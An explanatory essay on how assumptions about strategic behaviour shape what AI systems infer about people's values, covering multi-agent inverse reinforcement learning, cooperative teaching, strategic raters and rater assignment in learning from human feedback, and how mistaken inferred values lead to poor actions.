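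For Ann, the assumptions in the earlier comparison gave values of x from 1.15 to 6, apart from the case that allowed any value. She would play U when sure of L only if x is above 2, so this range doesn't settle whether she would. If the analyst learned that she expected L 60% of the time and that her precision was at least 1, the range would shrink to between 3.25 and 4.67. That would be enough to conclude that she would play U if she were sure of L, but not to tell whether she prefers U against L to D against R, because D against R is worth 4 to her. A range across several assumptions contains the true value only if at least one of them is close enough to the truth, so adding more models doesn't guarantee that the range will contain it.

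### Averaging over models

The analyst can instead give each model a weight and average the results. Equal weights on Nash equilibrium (4.67), QRE (3.25), level 1 (4.31) and level 2 sure of L (1.15) give an average x of 3.35. Putting 70% of the weight on level 2 and dividing the rest equally gives 2.03. Ann's record alone does little to help the analyst choose the weights, because all four models can account for her playing U 30% of the time. Data from other conditions would help, because the models predict different responses from her when Ben's behaviour or her own payoffs change.

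Averaging can also cover degrees of rationality within one model. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* starts from a range of possibilities for how close to optimal the agents are, rather than fixing one behavioural assumption. In simulations, its method inferred rewards significantly better than methods that fixed one. The result still depends on the initial weights. If an analyst gave equal weight to a person's true values and to their exact opposites, each paired with the planner that makes them fit the person's behaviour, the average would be zero whatever the person did.

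## Consequences for AI systems that learn values from social data

An analyst who averages over several models can tell readers how much the answer depends on the weight given to each model. But an AI system that learns values from behaviour usually has to act on its answer, and may do so thousands of times before anyone checks that answer.

Many such systems use inverse reinforcement learning, which takes a record of what someone did and infers a reward function, which gives the person's payoff at each step. The system can then find its own way to earn high rewards, including in situations the person never faced. In the multi-agent form, what happens next depends on everyone's actions, and the system infers a reward function for each person. It therefore needs a behavioural assumption, just as an economist does.

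*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bergerson, 2021) reviews the early methods, many of which assumed Nash equilibrium. Bergerson objected that the assumption requires players to know too much about one another and compute too much, and that people often depart from equilibrium. He favoured looser concepts, such as correlated equilibrium and noisy best response, and methods in which agents reason about each other in steps or update as they go.

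One set of results in the review shows how little the tests of that time could establish. On two simulated grid games, a method that assumed Nash equilibrium recovered the rewards with no error, and one that assumed correlated equilibrium had an error of at most 0.0013. Methods that treated each agent as if it were alone had errors of about 0.3. Modelling the interaction clearly reduced the error, but the test couldn't show which equilibrium to assume, because the agents made no mistakes and an algorithm matched to each assumption had generated their behaviour.

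### What newer methods assume

In a quantal response equilibrium, Ann responds noisily to how Ben plays on average. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) instead models players as taking turns to revise their actions, each choosing by the logit rule given the others' current actions. If this goes on long enough, each combination of actions settles at a stable frequency. These frequencies together are called a logistic stochastic best response equilibrium.

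For Ann, this means looking separately at the rounds in which Ben plays L and those in which he plays R. Against R, U is worth 4 less to her than D, and she plays it 12.5% of the time, so

ln(0.125/0.875) = −4λ, which gives λ = 0.49.

Against L, she plays U 42% of the time, so

ln(0.417/0.583) = 0.49(x − 2), which gives **x = 1.31**.

Both the precision λ and x can now be estimated from the record, whereas the earlier calculations had to assume λ. But this works only if Ann can react to Ben's actual move. If they choose simultaneously, she can't, and the correlation between their actions must have some other source. The choice between these two accounts matters because an x of 1.31 means Ann prefers D whatever Ben does, while the Nash value of 4.67 means she strongly prefers U when he plays L.

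Yu and colleagues infer rewards by training two programs against each other. One is trained to distinguish recorded behaviour from imitations, and the other to produce imitations that the first classifies as recorded behaviour. The first program's mathematical form contains an explicit reward function. The team tested the method by training artificial agents on three existing simulated tasks with known reward functions, then comparing the inferred rewards with the true ones. The table shows the correlation between the two, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

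| Task | Yu and colleagues' method | Imitation method |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents spread out to reach three landmarks | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| A speaker guides a listener to a landmark | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| One agent keeps another away from a target | 0.69 | 0.45 |

The comparison is a little unfair, since the imitation method aims only to copy behaviour. It copied very well in the speaker and listener task, where its agents scored −12.8, against −12.7 for the originals and −126 for agents that moved at random. Yet its correlation with the true rewards was only 0.61. In the landmark task, that correlation started high and fell sharply during training. Once the imitations are good enough, the program that judges them can no longer distinguish them from the originals, so its output contains less and less information about rewards.

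*Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) uses level-k reasoning with logit noise. Its level-0 driver pursues immediate rewards and treats other cars as stationary objects. The method starts with every level equally likely for each driver, updates those probabilities as the encounter unfolds, and adjusts the rewards to fit the observed driving. It was tested on recordings of real encounters in which one driver had to merge into the other's lane, with 30 used for training and 15 for testing.

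| Assumption about the drivers | Decisions to yield or go reproduced correctly |
|---|---|
| Levels differ and must be inferred | 93% |
| Everyone is at level 1 | 73% |
| Each responds to the other's known path | 60% |

The gap between 93% and 73% is only three of the 15 test encounters. Nobody knows these drivers' true rewards, so Tian and colleagues could judge the inferred rewards only by whether they reproduced the driving and seemed plausible. The method recovered known rewards well in simulations, but the simulated agents reasoned exactly as it assumes, and Tian and colleagues describe their comparison with other methods there as a sanity check.

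Aguirre Salazar and colleagues varied how the simulated behaviour arose. They compared their correlated equilibrium method with an older equilibrium method and with a logit method, in which both players keep making logit responses to the last round. When the data came from a correlated equilibrium of a traffic game with known weights, the new equilibrium method had an average error of 0.017, compared with 0.043 for the logit method and 0.111 for the older equilibrium method. When a signal told simulated drivers what to do, the new equilibrium method predicted 86.4% of actions and the older one 41.8%. When the signal was removed and the drivers acted independently, neither equilibrium method fitted the behaviour well, and the logit method predicted 72.6% of actions.

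More data did not reliably reduce the error when the equilibrium assumption was wrong. In a version of the game Chicken, the logit method's error rose from 0.155 to 0.433 when the sample doubled from 500 to 1,000 rounds, then fell to 0.131 at 2,000. The correlated equilibrium method's assumption was correct in this case, and its error fell steadily from 0.133 to 0.084.

A more flexible design leaves the behavioural assumption out of the reward model. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the long-run value of each action by averaging over what the agent believes the others will do. The result is a quantal response equilibrium if that belief matches the others' actual behaviour, and level-k reasoning if it matches how agents one level down would behave. The rest of the calculation stays the same, much as Ann's equation keeps its form whatever we put in for b.

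In practice, Zhang and colleagues set the belief equal to the recorded behaviour, so their published results all assume roughly correct beliefs. They leave the joint inference of beliefs and rewards to future work. The method is convenient for studying animals or people because it needs only a fixed set of recordings and no simulator.

Tests of the new method used three simulated games with known rewards. In one, two agents could each collect private gems worth 1 or cooperate to collect a gem worth 6, and the recordings contained equal amounts of cooperative and competitive play. The original agents earned 3.58 on average, and agents trained by the new method earned 2.95. Yu and colleagues' method earned 0.52 because it learned only the competitive behaviour. A system that relied on that method would predict no cooperation from agents who had cooperated half the time. In a version of the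 game with continuous movement, the new method's agents earned more than the originals (3.98 against 3.34), although the inferred rewards correlated with the true ones at only about 0.65.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to pairs of mice that got a reward only if both went to the same place. One mouse in each pair tended to lead. Judging by the inferred rewards, followers valued being close to their partner more than leaders did, a statistically significant difference across five pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that followers are motivated to stay near the leader. But a mouse that cared only about the reward, and expected its partner to know where to go, would also stay close. In the model, rewards could depend only on the animals' positions and the distance between them, so it had no separate way to represent staying close as a means of getting the reward.

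Unlike the auction experiments, none of these four papers tests its method on people whose true values the researchers knew. Reward learning has also usually assumed that a person acts the same way throughout the recording, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers rewards from someone who is still learning what to do.

### When people know they are teaching

Someone who shows a household robot how to load a dishwasher is trying to teach it, unlike the people in these recordings, and may exaggerate a movement or take a longer route to communicate something. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning models this as a game in which the person and the robot receive the same payoff but only the person knows the reward function. The person therefore has a reason to choose informative actions, and the robot has a reason to interpret them as chosen to inform it.

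Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that knows the pavement is always allowed but has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person, who is just trying to reach her destination, is equally likely to take either route, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to both rules and then sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes she is literal, it now assigns a one-third probability to grass being allowed, but if it assumes she is a teacher, it is certain that grass is forbidden. If she was literal and grass is allowed, that certainty is badly wrong, and seeing her take the pavement again will not correct it. Reading a teacher literally is a milder mistake, because the robot draws the right conclusion from her choice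 but with too little confidence.

Milli and Dragan proved that this ordering holds in every game where the two share a payoff:

teacher read as teacher ≥ teacher read literally ≥ literal person read literally ≥ literal person read as teacher.

The outer two inequalities hold because a robot does best when its assumption about the person is correct. The middle one holds because a teacher adapts her behaviour to a robot that reads her literally, so she does at least as well with that robot as a literal person would.

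The theorem ranks results, not how much is lost through each error. A robot that reads a teacher literally could still miss a large gain if teaching would have worked very well. The theorem does imply that the literal robot has the better worst case, which is a good reason to prefer it when the designer has no idea how people will behave.

Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 people who moved around a grid with coloured tiles. Each of three colours could be safe or lose the player 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own points. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that the learner's points would add to their bonus. As the theorem predicts, inferences were significantly worse when a robot treated the first group as teachers than when it read the second group literally. Even with people who were trying to teach,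 the robot that assumed teaching did slightly worse than the one that read them literally, although that difference was not significant.

The likely reason is that people differ in how much they teach, and these differences hurt a robot more if it assumes people are teaching. Estimating how much each person was teaching didn't help. Milli and Dragan also found that a model that predicts people's actions better can lead the robot to worse conclusions about rewards, as happened with some economic models fitted to laboratory games.

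### Ratings and posts as moves in a game

People who rate an AI system's answers may want different things from it, unlike a teacher and her robot, who want the same thing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a model infers rewards from the comparisons, and developers train the system to earn high rewards. Developers usually model the comparisons with the logit rule, setting λ to 1. If a rater prefers one answer to another 73% of the time, the rule implies that the preferred answer is worth 1 more to her. The rule leaves out what she expects the other raters to do and how she thinks the developers will use her comparisons.

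Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who care about how the final system behaves and may answer as if they had other values. Suppose three people's ratings determine how cautious a chatbot is. Their true weights on caution are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.3, and the system becomes as cautious as possible if the average is positive and as incautious as possible if it is negative. If all three answer honestly, the average is about 0.03 and the chatbot is cautious. If the third person answers as if her weight were −1, the average falls to −0.2 and the chatbot becomes incautious, as she wanted. A developer who assumes she answered honestly will also overestimate her dislike of caution by a factor of more than three.

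Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that in the worst case a single strategic rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, one rater exaggerates the importance of a feature that nobody, including her, cares about, to pull the whole system towards her other preferences.

If a method for learning from k raters ensures that honesty is always each rater's best choice, then in the worst case it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit. The proof turns ratings into votes and applies a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options.

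They therefore propose a compromise that takes the median of the raters' inferred weights on each feature and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. In the chatbot example, the median is 0.2 whether or not the third person exaggerates, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. But the median also does not reflect how strongly she feels. If her true weight were −0.9, the three would be better off on average with an incautious chatbot, but the median would still make it cautious.

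The guarantee for this method is only approximate, and it requires that the system can set each feature independently of the others. A chatbot probably cannot do this if more caution means fewer useful answers. One part of the error the guarantee allows shrinks as the number of raters grows, but another part grows unless each rater also makes more comparisons. If the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep that second part constant. These results describe what raters could gain, but don't show how many would try to gain it.

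Honest ratings can also mislead, because somebody decides who rates what. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026) examines a collector who steers a model only through these assignments, while every rater is truthful and the training procedure stays the same. Suppose half of a community likes long answers and half likes short ones. The collector sends all the items they disagree on to the people who like long answers, and an equal number of uncontroversial items to the others. Everyone rates the same number of items, so checking participation would reveal no problem, but the model learns that the community likes long answers.

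Posts, clicks and purchases are also moves in games whose rules platforms set and often keep secret. If a platform gives an author a reward worth 3 to her for an angry post, and the discomfort of writing it lowers her payoff by 1, she will write it. A system that learns values from her posts may conclude that she enjoys anger, although she would stop writing angry posts if the platform stopped rewarding them.

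*DIML* (An and Du, 2026) addresses the reverse problem of inferring a platform's hidden rules from how people's behaviour changes over time. In its model, each participant keeps a score for every action, updates it with what the action would have earned in each round, and favours actions with higher scores. In simulations, including road tolls and public goods subsidies, the method recovered the payoff differences that behaviour can reveal. But it attributes every payoff to the platform's rules, so it would count the author's discomfort as part of the payment, just as a method that infers preferences would attribute the payment to her taste. Her posts reveal only the net gain of 2, and separating the payment from the discomfort requires knowing the payment or seeing it change.

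### How a wrong value becomes a harmful action

A driver, Dana, has to decide at a junction whether to go or wait. Waiting has a utility of −2 for her. Going has a utility of 0 if the other car holds back and −10 if it doesn't, because of the near miss. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it won't hold back, so going has an expected utility of −3. She chooses by the logit rule with λ = 1, so she waits 73% of the time.

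A system that learns from her driving uses the true rate at which other cars fail to hold back, which is only 5%, and assumes that she knows it too. It therefore calculates that going has an expected loss of only 0.5. It can explain why she waits so often only by inferring that waiting has a loss of −0.5 for her, which means that she likes waiting.

If the system then drives Dana's car, it will wait at an empty junction, because it counts each wait as a gain of 0.5 when she actually loses 2. If two such cars meet, each will wait even when it is certain that the other will wait too. With her true values, the car would go as soon as the chance of the other going fell below 20%. The error may also be hard to detect, because other drivers who learn that this car always waits would push ahead more often, and new recordings would make Dana's fear look justified.

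Something similar happened in Tian and colleagues' simulations. When they assumed that every driver was at level 1, the weights they inferred for both cars shifted towards safety and comfort. With their preferred model, they inferred that the drivers with right of way cared more about progress and comfort. They then used the level-1 model to recreate an encounter in which both real drivers had at first accelerated. The simulated cars both tried to give way, and one merged only when it was about to run out of road. The wrong weights may not have been the only cause of this standoff, because the simulated cars also reasoned at level 1, each expecting the other to ignore it.

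Small errors do the most damage where people respond strongly to each other. *Game-to-Real Gap* (Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) studies players who each compute an equilibrium from their own model of the game and play their part of it. It proves that arbitrarily small differences between the players' models can make a player's actual cost exceed the expected cost by any amount.

Two players are enough to show this. Suppose a player who puts in effort u, while the other puts in v, earns

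u(av + 1) − u²/2,

where a measures how much the other's effort helps her. If a is 0.99 for both, each should choose an effort of 100 and will earn 5,000. Now suppose that a is 0.99 for the first player and 0.98 for the second, and each assumes that the other is the same. The first still chooses 100, but the second chooses 50, and the first earns 50 instead of 5,000. With 0.50 and 0.49 in place of 0.99 and 0.98, the same error would reduce her earnings only from 2 to 1.96. An AI system that plans around other people's values can therefore tolerate some error where they hardly react to one another, but perhaps very little in a market or a traffic jam where each reaction sets off the next.

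### When prediction is enough

One response is that an AI system often needs only to predict what people will do. If a car can predict that Dana will wait, it can plan its route whether she likes waiting or fears a collision. As long as she meets the same kinds of driver under the same rules, the wrong explanation predicts her behaviour as well as the right one, and a model that imitates it well would need no explanation.

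This argument is sound for a system that only watches, but it fails when the system plays the game itself. Suppose an AI system replaces Ben and tells Ann that it will always play L. All the assumptions in the table fit her record of playing U 30% of the time, but they lead to different predictions about what she will do now. They also differ on whether this is better for her than the system always playing R, in which case she could play D and get 4.

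| Assumption | Inferred x | Ann plays U if the system always plays L | Which should it play for Ann's sake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 4.67 | 100% | L |
| Quantal response equilibrium, λ = 1 | 3.25 | 78% | R |
| Level 1, λ = 1 | 4.31 | 91% | L |
| Level 2 and sure of L, λ = 1 | 1.15 | 30% | R |
| Logit response to Ben's actual move | 1.31 | 42% | R |

If the true x is 3.25 and the system assumes Nash equilibrium, it will play L, and Ann will get at most 3.25 instead of 4. Her behaviour may not reveal the mistake, since she will play U most of the time, roughly as the system predicted.

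An and Du test separately whether a model imitates behaviour and whether it predicts behaviour under changed conditions. In simulations, their method did well at both, and it needed only the differences between a player's payoffs. So a system can sometimes predict people's responses to new rules without learning everything about their values.

Even with perfect predictions of this kind, the system would not know which action to take in Ben's place if it knew none of Ann's payoffs in advance. As in the Nash calculation, adding 3 to both of her payoffs against R would not change her choices. But it could change whether L or R is better for her, and the system controls which of them she faces. To find out which is better, the system would have to ask her or give her a different choice, such as whether to pay for it to play R instead of L.
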